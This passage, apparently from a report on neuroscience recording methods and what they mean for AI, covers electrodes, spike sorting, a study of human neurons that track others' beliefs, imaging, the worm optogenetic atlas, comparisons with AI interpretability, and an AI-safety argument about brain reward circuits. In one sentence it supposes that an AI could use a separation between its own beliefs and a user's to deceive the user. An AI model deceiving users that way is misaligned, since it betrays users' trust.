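Patch clamp gives the most detail. An experimenter presses a glass pipette with a tip about a thousandth of a millimetre wide against a neuron and applies suction until the membrane seals to the glass. Breaking the membrane under the tip connects an electrode in the pipette to the inside of the cell. The electrode then records spikes and the much smaller voltage changes that incoming signals produce, including those too weak to trigger a spike. The experimenter can also inject a known current and measure how the cell responds, which a wiring diagram does not show. But patch clamp usually records from one cell at a time, and recordings in living animals seldom last much more than an hour.

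An extracellular electrode sits in the fluid between cells, where a spike produces a signal of perhaps a tenth of a millivolt. It detects spikes from nearby neurons but not the inputs that led to them. Neuropixels probes, which thousands of laboratories use, carry rows of tiny extracellular electrodes on thin strips of silicon called shanks. The 2.0 version has 5,120 recording sites on four shanks but can read only 384 at once, so experimenters must choose between recording densely in a few regions and sparsely in many. *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication* (Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version that can read 1,536 sites at once.

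Other devices stay in the brain for months or years. The Utah array, a grid of about 100 short needles that surgeons press into the surface of the cortex, is the basis of many brain-computer interfaces for paralysed people. Researchers have also implanted arrays in macaques and used some of the recordings to train vision models. Each needle of a standard Utah array records at only one depth, and the signals tend to weaken over time, partly because scar tissue forms around the needles.

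Surgeons looking for the source of a patient's epilepsy place larger electrodes on the surface of the brain or deep inside it. These contacts are usually a millimetre or more across and record local field potentials, slower voltage changes that reflect the combined activity of thousands of cells or more. The recordings show to within milliseconds when a patch of tissue responds, but not which cells respond. If half the cells in a patch became active for one thought and the other half for its opposite, the field potential might look the same both times.

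### Assigning spikes to cells

An extracellular electrode often picks up several neurons at once. Spike sorting assigns each recorded pulse to a cell. Software first filters out slow voltage changes and marks every pulse that stands out from the background noise. It then groups pulses with similar shapes, assuming that each group comes from one neuron. On a dense probe, a single spike appears at several neighbouring sites, and the differences in its size across them help to locate the cell.

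The software can merge two similar cells into one, split one cell into two, or miss spikes altogether. Two neurons that spike at once produce a combined pulse that doesn't resemble either neuron's own. The brain also moves slightly against the probe, which changes the shape of a cell's pulses during a recording. Experimenters rarely have an independent record of which cell spiked, so they rely on indirect checks.

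One check that a group of pulses came from a single neuron uses the fact that a neuron can't spike again immediately after a spike. In *Single-neuronal predictions of others' beliefs in humans*, Jamali, Grannan and colleagues (2021) accepted a group only if at least 99% of its spikes were 2 milliseconds or more apart. This test is weak for neurons that rarely spike. In one part of the study, neurons averaged about 1.5 spikes a second. If the software merged two unrelated neurons that each spiked at that rate, only about 0.3% of the gaps between spikes would be shorter than 2 milliseconds, so the merged pair would pass. The team therefore also required the pulse shapes to be clearly distinct and stable.

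Sorting greatly affects how many neurons a study reports. The International Brain Laboratory's map of the mouse brain was mentioned earlier for its "more than 600,000 neurons". *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) explains that the sorting software produced 621,733 units, some of which mix spikes from several neurons. After strict quality checks, 75,708 well-isolated neurons (12%) remained.

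### How much of a brain electrodes cover

If an experimenter records 5,000 of a mouse's 70 million or so neurons at once, near the upper end of what electrodes can do, the coverage is

5,000 ÷ 70,000,000 ≈ 0.00007, or 0.007%.

That is one neuron in 14,000, and typical recordings cover far less.

| Recording in a mouse | Neurons at once | Share of the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Two probes in the brain-wide map, at its average of 108 well-isolated neurons per probe | About 216 | 0.0003% |
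| Two of the new 1,536-channel probes | About 1,139 | 0.0016% |
| Worked example | 5,000 | 0.007% |

Coverage of pairs is much lower. To study how one neuron's activity relates to another's, an experimenter has to record both at the same time. Recording 5,000 neurons out of 70 million captures only about one pair in 200 million. Repeating the experiment with the probes elsewhere increases coverage of neurons faster than coverage of pairs. Chang and colleagues compared one recording from two of their probes with four simulated recordings from smaller probes, using the same total number of channels. The single large recording revealed more statistical links between neurons.

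The sample is also biased towards active cells, because an electrode can detect a neuron only when it spikes. Jamali and colleagues advanced their electrodes until they detected a cell, then waited four to five minutes to confirm that the signal was stable. They did not choose cells based on whether they responded to the task, but they would still tend to miss a neuron that spiked once every ten minutes. Large cells are over-represented too, because their spikes produce stronger signals.

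Recording time is limited too. In an acute session, the experimenter inserts a probe, records for at most a few hours and removes it. Tissue shifts and animals lose interest. In the brain-wide map, mice completed 645 trials per session on average, and they became slower and less accurate towards the end. Implanted probes can record over many days, but it's hard to be sure that similar pulses recorded days apart came from the same cell. These limits make electrodes better suited to studying decisions that take seconds than social attachments that form over weeks.

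### Open recordings from mice

The brain-wide map's main strength is that every mouse performed the same task. Twelve laboratories trained mice to look for a striped pattern on the left or right of a screen and turn a wheel to bring it to the centre. A correct choice earned a drop of water, and a mistake brought a burst of noise and a two-second delay. The pattern varied from obvious to invisible. It appeared on the left 80% of the time in some blocks of trials and on the right 80% of the time in others, with no signal when the odds changed. The mice learned these odds well enough to choose correctly on 58.7% of trials when the pattern was invisible.

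The laboratories made 699 probe insertions on a regular grid through one side of the brain, so the choice of regions did not depend on a theory of where decisions happen. Every laboratory also recorded from one shared location to check that their results agreed. Signals about the pattern's position appeared in the visual part of the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, after about 34 milliseconds and in primary visual cortex after about 42. Some midbrain and hindbrain areas followed at 100 to 120 milliseconds. Activity related to the coming movement appeared almost everywhere, and responses to reward were also widespread.

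These data also show how easily decoders, statistical models that predict a variable such as the pattern's side from neural activity, can be misinterpreted. Trained mice chose correctly on about 81% of trials, so the side of the pattern and the side of the choice usually matched. A decoder that seems to detect what the mouse saw may therefore be using activity related to its upcoming choice. When Meshulam and colleagues tested individual neurons while holding the choice and other variables constant, only 0.5% responded to the pattern's side. This may be partly because many of the recorded visual neurons respond to other parts of the screen.

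The map combines recordings from many mice, each covering only part of the brain. *Inpainting the Neural Picture* (2025) describes a method for inferring activity in areas that a given mouse's probes missed. It used 20 of the map's sessions and eight brain areas, with three to seven areas covered in each session. Nobody has recorded all 279 areas in one animal, so the data can't directly show how all of them work together on a single trial.

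The Allen Institute released earlier Neuropixels surveys that concentrate on vision. In the first, researchers used up to six probes at once in each mouse and recorded from six areas of visual cortex and two of the thalamus while the animals watched gratings, photographs and film clips. A later survey added a task in which mice licked a spout when a repeated image changed. The surveys cover fewer regions than the brain-wide map but use a much richer set of images, so they are more useful for studying robust perception. The brain-wide map is better for tracing how a stimulus leads to an action. None of these datasets includes social behaviour.

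### Neurons that track other people's beliefs

Mineault and colleagues list theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others think, among the human capacities worth copying in AI. The standard test is the false-belief task. For example, you and Tom see a jar on a table, Tom leaves, and you move the jar to a cupboard. You are then asked where Tom thinks the jar is. To answer "on the table", you have to keep his belief separate from what you know to be true.

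Jamali and colleagues put such questions to patients during brain surgery. The main experiment had eleven participants, of whom seven had essential tremor, three had Parkinson's disease and one had dystonia, a disorder of muscle control. All were about to receive deep brain stimulators. Surgeons keep such patients awake and routinely record from fine electrodes to find the right spot for the stimulator. The team paused the five electrodes in the frontal cortex on their way to the target and recorded 212 neurons over 17 sessions, about 12 at a time.

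The patients listened to short recorded stories, each followed by a question. In one comparison, they imagined photographing the jar before moving it, then had to say where it was in the picture. Like the false-belief story, this requires remembering where the jar used to be, but it doesn't require reasoning about anyone's beliefs. In another comparison, the jar never moved, so Tom's belief was true. The question was the same as in the false-belief story, so its wording could not explain any difference in neural activity.

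The team trained a linear decoder on 80% of the trials, tested it on the remaining 20%, and repeated this 200 times with different random splits. Of the 212 neurons, 42 distinguished questions about beliefs from questions about physical facts. Decoding from all 42 together was 83% accurate, where chance was 50%. A set of 49 neurons distinguished true beliefs from false ones, with a combined accuracy of 78%. These neurons had already passed a test of the same distinction, so a random sample of neurons from the area would probably do worse.

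Several controls make the result more convincing:

- **Outdated facts.** The decoder trained on true and false beliefs fell to 50%, or pure chance, when the team applied it to photographs that were still accurate or out of date. The neurons were therefore not simply signalling that something had changed.
- **Tom's knowledge.** In some stories, Tom watched through a window as the jar moved. The decoder could distinguish these from the usual false-belief stories with 77% accuracy, although the jar moved in both.
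- **The patient's own beliefs.** Four more patients, who contributed 112 neurons, also judged whether their own imagined beliefs were true. A decoder trained on other people's beliefs scored 49% on these trials.
- **Harder reasoning.** Neurons distinguished true from false beliefs about equally well when the question concerned what Mary thinks Tom believes.
- **Guessing.** Fourteen healthy volunteers who heard the questions without the stories chose the right answer 52% of the time, close to chance.

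The neurons also carried some information about what Tom believed, such as whether the item was a food or a container. Their activity was related to whether patients answered correctly. The decoder reached 72% accuracy on questions they got right, but only 56% on those they got wrong.

Of the 212 cells, 49 distinguished true from false beliefs, 46 distinguished accurate from outdated photographs, and 11 did both. If the two abilities were independent, the expected overlap would be 49 × 46 ÷ 212, or about 10.6 cells. A neuron that tracked beliefs was therefore no less likely than any other to track physical facts, so these recordings are not evidence that the brain has a dedicated set of "belief neurons". The pattern of activity across the group differed between beliefs and photographs, which is why the decoder failed to transfer from one to the other.

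The team later reconstructed the electrode positions and found that they were further back and further to the side than it had first reported. In brain scans, theory-of-mind activity generally appears in front of these positions, so the neurons may belong to a broader area than the one identified in scans. Other researchers who want to check this have to request the data from the team.

The study suggests that a simple decoder can separate a brain's representations of the world, of another person's view of the world, and of its own beliefs. An AI assistant needs a similar separation to notice that a user is mistaken. It could also use that separation to deceive the user, so copying this property would not by itself make a system safer.

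### Word meaning and social judgement

Members of the same group later looked for neurons that respond to the meaning of words (Jamali, Grannan and colleagues, 2024, *Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution*). They recorded from the left frontal cortex of 13 surgical patients listening to sentences. Fine tungsten electrodes yielded 133 neurons in ten patients, and Neuropixels probes yielded 154 in the other three, about seven times as many per session.

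The researchers sorted the words into nine categories, such as foods, animals and actions, using word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place words with similar meanings close together. About one neuron in six responded selectively, usually to just one category. A decoder that used all 48 selective neurons identified a word's category 36% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. With a smaller set of neurons, a decoder trained on the sentences still reached 28% on stories that were not in its training data. Unsorted pulses also allowed decoding above chance, so the result did not depend on perfect spike sorting.

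The neurons' responses depended on context, and they became much less selective when patients heard the same words in a random order. By contrast, *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses* (2025) found that neurons in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, responded similarly regardless of context. The two studies looked at different parts of the brain, so they could both be right. The medial temporal lobe may store a stable concept while frontal cortex determines what a word means in a particular sentence.

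Some medial temporal neurons, called concept neurons, respond to one person or object in many forms. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* recorded 1,415 neurons in patients who had learned a story. Neurons for the story's concepts became active again during deep sleep, often together, but not in the order of the story. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* (2026) explains that concept neurons can also acquire new associations within hours. If people repeatedly see an item that activates a neuron paired with one that doesn't, the neuron starts responding to both. This is one of the few ways to watch a human neuron link two concepts. It is relevant to how innate drives become attached to learned concepts, although the pairings here involve no drive.

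Davis, Perl and colleagues (2026) studied social motivation more directly in *Single neurons in the human substantia nigra encode social learning signals*, a preprint posted in September 2026. They recorded from surgical patients playing the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and neither gets anything if the other rejects the offer. The substantia nigra contains many neurons that release dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from reward. Cells that were probably of this type tracked whether an offer was better or worse than the norm the patient had come to expect, and did so more strongly when the opponent appeared as a human avatar than as a computer. The team found no significant effect in a neighbouring region, the globus pallidus.

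If other groups confirm this, it would suggest that the brain uses part of its reward system to learn social norms. AI developers might find that useful, since they also train systems with reward signals. But the finding doesn't show how the brain calculates what counts as a fair offer, and an engineer would need to copy that calculation.

Confirmation may be slow. *Linguistics and human brain* (2026) notes that single-neuron recordings remain rare in language research because they require specialised clinical or experimental settings and often cover little of the brain. The recordings also come from patients with neurological conditions, and surgeons choose the recording sites for medical reasons.

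### Why decoding does not establish a circuit

When a decoder can predict a belief from neural activity, the activity contains information about that belief. This is evidence of a representation, but it doesn't show where the information came from, how the brain computed it or whether any other neuron uses it.

Researchers can find activity related to movement nearly everywhere in a mouse's brain, but it's unlikely that every region helps cause each movement. Meshulam and colleagues point out that experimenters have sometimes silenced regions whose activity seemed important for a decision and found little change in behaviour.

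The order in which brain regions respond doesn't prove that one drives another, either. Chang and colleagues trained mice to lick a moving spout and sometimes moved it backwards unexpectedly. Signals of the change appeared first in motor cortex and later in the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure, which the team took as evidence that the cortex drives the correction. But an unrecorded region could have sent the signal to both, reaching the colliculus later. The team also reported statistical links between neurons, in which one cell's past activity helps to predict another's, but these could arise without any connection between the two cells.

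Language research has a similar problem. Some studies have found that brain activity before a word begins carries information about that word, and have concluded that the brain predicts the next word, much as a language model does. *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding* (2026) gives another explanation. Neighbouring words in natural speech are related, so activity caused by one word can contain information about the next even if the brain predicts nothing.

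The belief study's result is harder to explain away because of its controls, and because decoding was worse when patients gave wrong answers. But misunderstandings could also explain the worse decoding. A patient who misunderstood the story would answer wrongly and would also lack the usual pattern of activity, whether or not those particular neurons produce the answer. The team found no difference in average firing between right and wrong answers, which makes a general lapse of attention less likely but doesn't exclude a misunderstanding.

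The team also could not examine how the neurons interact, because it recorded only about a dozen at a time. To test larger groups, it combined trials from different sessions and patients as if the cells had been active together. No connectome exists for any of these patients. The team did not switch the neurons on or off either, so it could not show that the brain uses the information decoded from them. Interpretability researchers who train linear decoders, or probes, on an AI model have the same problem, but they can overwrite activations to test whether the model uses the information. In patients, surgeons can pass current through an electrode, but this affects many neighbouring cells at once, so it can't test the 49 belief-tracking neurons separately from the cells between them.

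## Imaging and switching neurons with light

Electrodes detect single spikes but reach at most a few thousand neurons at once, and current from an electrode affects every cell nearby. Microscopes can film far more neurons, and a laser can activate one of them without activating its neighbours. The main drawback of these optical methods is their imprecise timing.

### Filming calcium and voltage

A resting neuron contains very little free calcium. When it spikes, channels in its membrane open and calcium flows in. In calcium imaging, experimenters give the animal a gene for a protein such as GCaMP, which glows more brightly under a laser when calcium binds to it. A microscope films the glow, and software turns each cell's brightness into a trace of its activity.

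The trace changes much more slowly than the spikes behind it. The glow from one spike can take a second or more to fade, so a rapid series of spikes produces one smooth bump. Software can roughly estimate how often the neuron spiked from the bump, but it can't recover the exact timing. If neuron A always spiked five milliseconds before neuron B in one animal and five milliseconds after it in another, the two films would look the same, even though A could be driving B in the first animal but not in the second. Inhibition is also hard to see, because a neuron that is already silent can't become noticeably dimmer.

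The microscope also limits time resolution because it scans a brain one plane at a time, and whole-brain films often contain only about one complete scan per second. Some motor neurons in zebrafish embryos fire bursts at 40 to 50 spikes a second, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, so dozens of spikes can occur between scans.

Voltage imaging uses proteins that sit in the cell membrane and change brightness with the voltage across it. They react within milliseconds, so a fast enough camera can record individual spikes. But the membrane is thin and holds few of these proteins, and a camera taking hundreds of images a second collects little light per image. The signals are therefore weak and the recordings short. In one demonstration described by Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers imaged 25,000 to 33,000 neurons in a single larval zebrafish at more than 200 images a second.

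### Light sheets, paired photons and light beads

In light-sheet microscopy, a laser illuminates one thin plane of tissue from the side while a camera photographs the whole plane from above. The sheet then moves to the next depth. The method is fast, but it works best in transparent tissue. A fish can also see the scattered laser light, which may interfere with whatever the experimenter is showing it.

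Two-photon microscopy works in more opaque tissue. It uses infrared light, which scatters less. Each infrared photon carries so little energy that a protein must absorb two almost simultaneously to glow. This happens only where the beam is most tightly focused, so the source of the glow can be located even if the light scatters on its way out. However, the microscope has to build up the image spot by spot. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a two-photon recording of 52,000 zebrafish neurons at one scan per second. Fish can't see infrared light, but their eyes absorb it, and too much can kill the fish.

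Light-beads microscopy speeds up two-photon imaging by splitting each laser pulse into a column of focused spots at different depths. The spots arrive a few billionths of a second apart, so the depth of each flash can be calculated from when it reaches the detector. A single sweep of the laser then covers a thick slab of tissue. Experimenters have used it to film about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex through a window in its skull.

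### Coverage by species

The table shows roughly how many neurons experimenters have filmed at once, based mainly on figures from Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Neurons filmed at once | Share of its neurons |
|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | About 150, in the head | About 50% |
| Larval zebrafish, calcium imaging | 70,000 to 80,000 | 70 to 80% |
| Larval zebrafish, voltage imaging | 25,000 to 33,000 | 25 to 33% |
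| Adult fruit fly | Tens of thousands | Well under 90% |
| Mouse | About a million, in the cortex | About 1.4% |
| Human | Nothing comparable | Close to zero |

According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once, either with single-spike precision or at the slower speed of calcium imaging. Haspel, Baker and colleagues (2023) are more optimistic about the worm. They write in *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system* that experimenters can already record all its neurons. The techniques may exist, but the large datasets so far cover mainly the head. The slowness of calcium imaging matters less in the worm, because only a few of its neurons seem to spike and the others respond with gradual changes in voltage.

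The million neurons imaged in mice lie near the surface, because deeper tissue scatters too much light. Experimenters can reach deeper structures, including those involved in social drives, by inserting a thin lens, but this damages the tissue above and gives a much smaller field of view. In people, the same methods would usually require adding a gene to brain cells and opening the skull, which would be hard to justify for research alone.

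### The recording behind ZAPBench

One of the most complete open recordings comes from a single six-day-old zebrafish. Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues (2025) released it as *ZAPBench*, a benchmark for models that forecast brain activity. They placed the fish in a virtual environment with its head held still and its tail free. Electrodes picked up signals from the tail. A computer used these signals to estimate how strongly the fish was trying to swim, and moved the scene accordingly.

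In the first ten minutes, stripes drifted forwards beneath the fish, as if a current were carrying it backwards, and it swam to hold its position. The researchers varied how far the scene moved for a given swimming effort, and the fish adjusted how hard it swam. Eight other conditions included moving dots, alternating light and dark images, and darkness.

A light-sheet microscope scanned 72 planes every 914 milliseconds, for 7,879 scans over two hours, so the top and bottom of the brain in a single scan can be imaged almost a second apart. The brain also changed shape during the session, so the team estimated the distortion in each scan and corrected it. The researchers marked about 2,000 neurons by hand and used them to train software, which identified 71,721 probable neurons.

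After the recording, the team imaged the same fish's brain with an electron microscope, and in 2025 proofreaders were still correcting the wiring diagram. Once the diagram is complete, researchers will be able to compare activity and wiring across most of one vertebrate's brain. Lueckmann told IBM that he hoped adding the wiring to forecasting models would make them more accurate and easier to interpret.

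The recording still covers only one fish, and that fish was too young for research on social drives. Zebrafish begin to shoal at nine or ten days old, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Experimenters can't wait much longer to film ordinary larvae, because pigment makes them opaque after a week or two, although some mutant strains stay clear. The recording also can't show directly which neurons influence which, because a flash of light may activate thousands of neurons together whether or not they affect one another.

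### Why activating neurons helps to establish causes

If neurons A and B are often active together, A may drive B, B may drive A, or a third neuron may drive both. An experimenter can distinguish these possibilities by activating A with light at random moments and watching B. If B reliably responds, a third neuron that normally drives both can't explain the result, because the experimenter chose when to activate A. A randomised trial has the same advantage over a survey. The experimenter still has to check that the light didn't activate B directly.

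Optogenetics lets experimenters control neurons with light by giving them a gene for a light-sensitive protein. Some of these proteins are channels that open under light and let in charged atoms, making the cell more likely to spike. Others silence the cell. If only one type of neuron carries the gene, a broad flash of light affects only that type. To activate individual cells, experimenters can aim a two-photon laser at them. Holographic stimulation shapes the laser beam into many spots, one on each chosen neuron, to activate a group together.

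The worm suits these experiments because its body is transparent and its neurons look much the same from one animal to the next, as *Optogenetic manipulation of neural activity in C. elegans* (2013) explains. In larval zebrafish, by contrast, reliably activating a single neuron is still difficult, and experimenters usually target whole regions.

### The worm signal propagation atlas

The most systematic experiment of this kind covered most pairs of neurons in the worm's head. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) activated neurons one at a time while filming the others. They needed a strain of worm, described in *TWISP*, in which every neuron carries a protein that activates it in response to purple light, an activity indicator that works with a different colour, and coloured labels that help researchers identify the cell. The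 protein and the indicator need different colours because the light used to film neurons could otherwise activate them too.

The worms were awake but immobilised. Every 30 seconds, a computer chose a neuron, mostly at random, and a laser stimulated it for up to half a second. Sessions lasted up to 40 minutes, so each worm received at most 80 stimulations, and all 113 worms together at most about 9,000. Each stimulation tested one neuron's effect on all the others in view. The team measured 23,433 pairs, or 66% of the possible pairs among the head's 188 neurons. These totals count A's effect on B separately from B's effect on A.

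Neurons' activity also fluctuates on its own, so the team compared the responses with recordings made without stimulation, and corrected for the large number of pairs. It called a pair "functionally connected" if activating one neuron reliably changed the other's activity, and 1,310 pairs (6%) passed this strict test. A second test identified pairs with no meaningful response, and many pairs passed neither test. About 11% of the functional connections were inhibitory, which is probably an underestimate because inhibition is hard to detect in a neuron that is already silent.

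The results partly agreed with the wiring. Neurons with a direct synapse between them were more likely to be functionally connected than neurons without one. For example, activating AVE also activated AVA, which receives many synapses from AVE. Both neurons are involved in backward movement. But a large fraction of directly wired pairs showed no functional connection, and some neurons responded strongly to cells that had almost no wired path to them.

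Synapse counts alone are not a fair prediction, because a signal can also travel through intermediate neurons. Randi and colleagues therefore simulated the whole network, taking connection strengths from the connectome and their signs from gene expression. Pairs for which the simulation predicted a large response tended to respond more. Across all pairs, however, the simulation was less accurate than guessing the average response every time (R² was below zero).

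Part of the mismatch came from signals that travel outside synapses. Neurons can release neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that drift through the surrounding fluid to any cell with a matching receptor. The team repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that lacked a protein that helps release neuropeptides and some other chemicals. In these worms, a smaller proportion of neuron pairs were functionally connected, and the responses matched the wiring better, though still poorly.

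The clearest example is the neuron RID, which has only a few weak outgoing synapses. Activating RID produced strong responses in three types of neuron that the simulation predicted would not respond. In the mutants, these responses shrank or disappeared. All three types have receptors for neuropeptides that RID produces. The shortest wired paths from RID to these neurons rely on single-contact synapses that appear in only one of four worm connectomes.

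The team also found 53 pairs of neurons that were functionally connected in worms without the mutation but not in the mutants. Signals between these pairs travelled about as fast as those between other functionally connected pairs. Neuroscientists had usually thought neuropeptides acted more slowly, by adjusting how easily neurons respond.

There is better evidence that the mismatch exists than for how large it is. The added genes slowed the worms' crawling to 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres a second, compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms, so their neural signals may also have been abnormal. The simulation also depended on assumptions about timing and other properties, and the test for "no connection" used an arbitrary threshold for how small a response had to be. These problems could explain some of the disagreement, but they don't easily explain why the responses to RID faded in the mutants.

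### Reading function from wiring

Randi and colleagues estimated the strengths and signs of the connectome's connections from the measured responses, without allowing any new connections. The fit improved but remained poor, so either the wiring diagram also omits important connections or the simulation was too simple in other ways. Neuropeptides account for some missing connections, but the poor fit in the mutants suggests that they are not the whole explanation. The worm's internal state may also matter, since a neuron often responded on one trial but not the next, and sometimes changed from excitation to inhibition.

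The atlas was also better than the wiring at predicting which neurons would be active together in an unstimulated worm. The simulation was less accurate than the atlas, and synapse counts were the least accurate. Some of the atlas's advantage came from the team's choice of six neurons to drive the predicted activity, because they picked the six that gave the best match.

Modellers have begun to use the atlas as a target for their simulations. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, published in December 2025, simulates a core group of neurons involved in crawling. Its developers stimulated each simulated neuron in turn and produced a response map to compare with the real one.

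The mismatch may be smaller in mammals. Randi and colleagues note that neuropeptides spread by diffusion, which may suit a worm's tiny head better than a large brain. But mammals use neuropeptides too, including oxytocin, which affects bonding and parental care.

An artificial network has no counterpart to a drifting neuropeptide, so the result doesn't show that interpretability researchers will fail to work out an AI model's behaviour from its weights. Large models are hard to understand for other reasons, including their size.

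### Proposals to perturb every neuron

The atlas records what happens when one neuron is active, but neurons usually respond to combinations of inputs. Two weak inputs may have no effect separately but a strong effect together. Haspel and colleagues propose stimulating the worm's neurons one at a time and in combination until researchers can predict how each one responds to its inputs. They would then combine these predictions into a simulation of the whole nervous system and test whether it behaves like real worms.

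The plan relies on very large numbers of worms. Fine channels would carry them to a microscope, and one machine could handle about 50,000 a year. The experimenters would breed worms in which each neuron has a 1 in 150 chance of being light-sensitive, then illuminate the whole animal to avoid aiming a laser at individual cells. On average, about two of a worm's 302 neurons would respond to the light. About 13% of worms would have no light-sensitive neurons and could serve as controls.

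Haspel and colleagues say that a year's work would be enough to measure the effects of all pairs of neurons, but their figures allow few repeat tests. Any particular pair would be light-sensitive together in one worm out of 150², or 22,500, so one machine would test it about twice a year. Any particular group of three would appear in one worm out of 150³, or about 3.4 million, so the same machine would test it about once in 67 years. More machines would help, but the number of combinations quickly becomes unmanageable as the groups get larger.

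Experimenters can reduce the number of experiments by keeping the perturbations small. *Discovering sparse control strategies in C. elegans* (2021) argues that they then need to study only pairs of targets, while the worm's activity stays close to normal. The argument is based on a model of neural activity, and small perturbations might not show what happens when the worm switches to a very different state.

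The plan also combines data from thousands of worms, which is difficult because worms are wired differently. Zanichelli and colleagues report that as many as 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between worms of the same age and sex. Haspel and colleagues want to measure this variation and include it in their simulations. Their initial goals exclude learning because it takes longer than the short recordings they plan.

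Haspel and colleagues also suggest mapping the wiring and molecules of some of the worms after stimulating them, which would help separate real differences between animals from gaps in the data. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* makes a similar proposal and presents the worm as a first step towards zebrafish, mice and perhaps eventually people.

Scaling up to even a larval zebrafish would be difficult. At the atlas's rate of one stimulation every 30 seconds, activating each of the larva's 100,000 neurons once would take 35 days, longer than most larvae stay transparent. Zanichelli and colleagues call a complete set of such experiments intractable during the larval stage. In September 2025 they still listed stimulating single neurons across the worm's nervous system as a project opportunity.

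Researchers can run experiments faster if they measure only behaviour. *Closed-loop targeted optogenetic stimulation of C. elegans populations* (2021) describes a system that tracks many worms at once and shines light on chosen parts of their bodies. This produces more data on how stimulation affects a worm's behaviour, but not on how the signal travels through its brain.

### Comparison with interventions on AI models

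Interpretability researchers use similar experiments to find out which parts of an AI model affect its output. In ablation, which is like silencing a neuron, they remove a unit's contribution, for example by setting its activation to zero, and see how the output changes. In activation patching, they run a model on two inputs and copy an activation from one run into the other. Suppose a model correctly says that the Colosseum is in Rome. If copying in an activation from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower makes it answer "Paris", that activation probably carries information about the landmark or its location.

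The nearest equivalent to activation patching in an animal would be to record which neurons respond to one picture, then use holographic stimulation to activate the same neurons while the animal looks at another. But the experimenter could copy the original activity only roughly. In the worm atlas, the laser was precise enough that moving it 4 micrometres along the beam's axis prevented a neuron from responding, but the same pulse could produce different amounts of activity on different trials. The team had to exclude stimulations that produced no detectable response in the target.

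AI researchers can also run many more trials, because a computer can make 9,000 interventions on a small model far faster than experimenters can prepare and film 113 worms. Each intervention on a model also has an exact control, the same run without the change, whereas the atlas team had to average over repeated trials and compare them with recordings of unstimulated worms. Even in AI models, testing every combination of units is impossible, since a model with a million units has about 500 billion pairs.

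Interventions on worms and AI models also have different side effects. Worms in the atlas carried genes that slowed them down, and the team had to immobilise them to keep the laser on target. Intervening on an AI model leaves its weights intact but can create a pattern of activations that no normal input would produce, so the model's response may reveal little about how it usually works. Patching reduces this risk by using activations from real inputs, although the mixture of two runs may still be unusual. Randi and colleagues took a similar precaution by choosing light pulses that produced responses about as large as those caused by natural odours.

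The absence of an effect is hard to interpret in both cases. If researchers silence one neuron or ablate one unit, other parts of the network may compensate, so the behaviour can stay the same even though that neuron or unit normally contributes to it.

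## Cell-type maps and the search for innate social drives

To activate one type of neuron with light, an experimenter has to know which types exist and which genes distinguish them. This information comes from transcriptomics, which measures RNA, the copies a cell makes of the genes it is using. Nearly all of an animal's cells carry the same genome, but a neuron that releases dopamine copies different genes from one that releases glutamate. Catalogues of these differences are also used as evidence in an argument about AI safety, because the parts of the brain that control innate drives have the most neuron types.

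### Counting cell types

In single-cell RNA sequencing, technicians break tissue into single cells or nuclei, tag each one's RNA with its own barcode and sequence everything together. The result is a table with a row for each cell and a column for each gene. Software groups cells with similar rows into clusters, and each cluster is a candidate cell type. An early landmark study of the mouse brain, described in *Deciphering Brain Complexity Using Single-cell Sequencing*, covered just over 3,000 cells, while recent atlases cover millions.

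Spatial transcriptomics preserves each cell's location, which is lost when tissue is broken up for sequencing. In MERFISH, a widely used version, researchers keep a thin slice of brain intact and wash it repeatedly with fluorescent probes that stick to specific RNA molecules. Each gene lights up in some rounds and not others, and the pattern identifies it. The method covers only genes chosen in advance, so *A molecularly defined and spatially resolved cell atlas* measured about 1,100 genes in some 8 million mouse cells and estimated the others by matching the imaged cells to sequenced ones.

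Neither technique shows what a cell does. In Patch-seq, an experimenter records from a neuron with a patch-clamp pipette, then sucks out some of its contents and sequences the RNA. This links the cell's electrical behaviour, and often its shape, to its type. Patch-seq handles one cell at a time, so researchers use it to interpret the clusters in the big atlases rather than to replace them.

*A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types* combines about 4 million sequenced cells with 4.3 million imaged ones from the whole adult mouse brain. It sorts them into a hierarchy of 34 classes, 338 subclasses, 1,201 supertypes and 5,322 clusters. The upper part of the brain, which includes the cortex, has far fewer types of neuron than the lower part, but they differ greatly from one another. *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, which uses separate data, likewise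 reports remarkably high diversity in the midbrain, the hindbrain and the hypothalamus, a small structure at the base of the brain that regulates hunger, temperature, hormones and much else. Identifying most of the second paper's clusters requires a combination of at least three genes, which makes it harder to target a single type with optogenetics.

The totals depend heavily on method. The review *Advances in the Comprehensive Tree Shrew Brain Atlas* lists another whole-brain mouse atlas with only 308 clusters, so 5,322 is not a definitive count of mouse brain cell types. The contrast between regions is better supported because it appears independently in two large atlases.

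### The case for mapping the brain's steering circuits

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, has built an argument on this contrast. Its best-known advocate is Adam Marblestone, a former Google DeepMind neuroscientist who heads Convergent Research, the organisation behind E11 Bio, and so has a stake in brain mapping. The argument has five steps:

1. One part of the brain learns from experience, and another part, which the genome largely specifies, steers that learning.
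2. The steering part generates rewards, and all human desires come directly or indirectly from them.
3. People are sometimes kind because some of these rewards are social and become attached to learned concepts.
4. An AI that learned as brains do would also need a reward function, and the wrong one would make it indifferent to human welfare.
5. Neuroscientists should therefore work out the steering circuits, ideally before they work out how the cortex learns.

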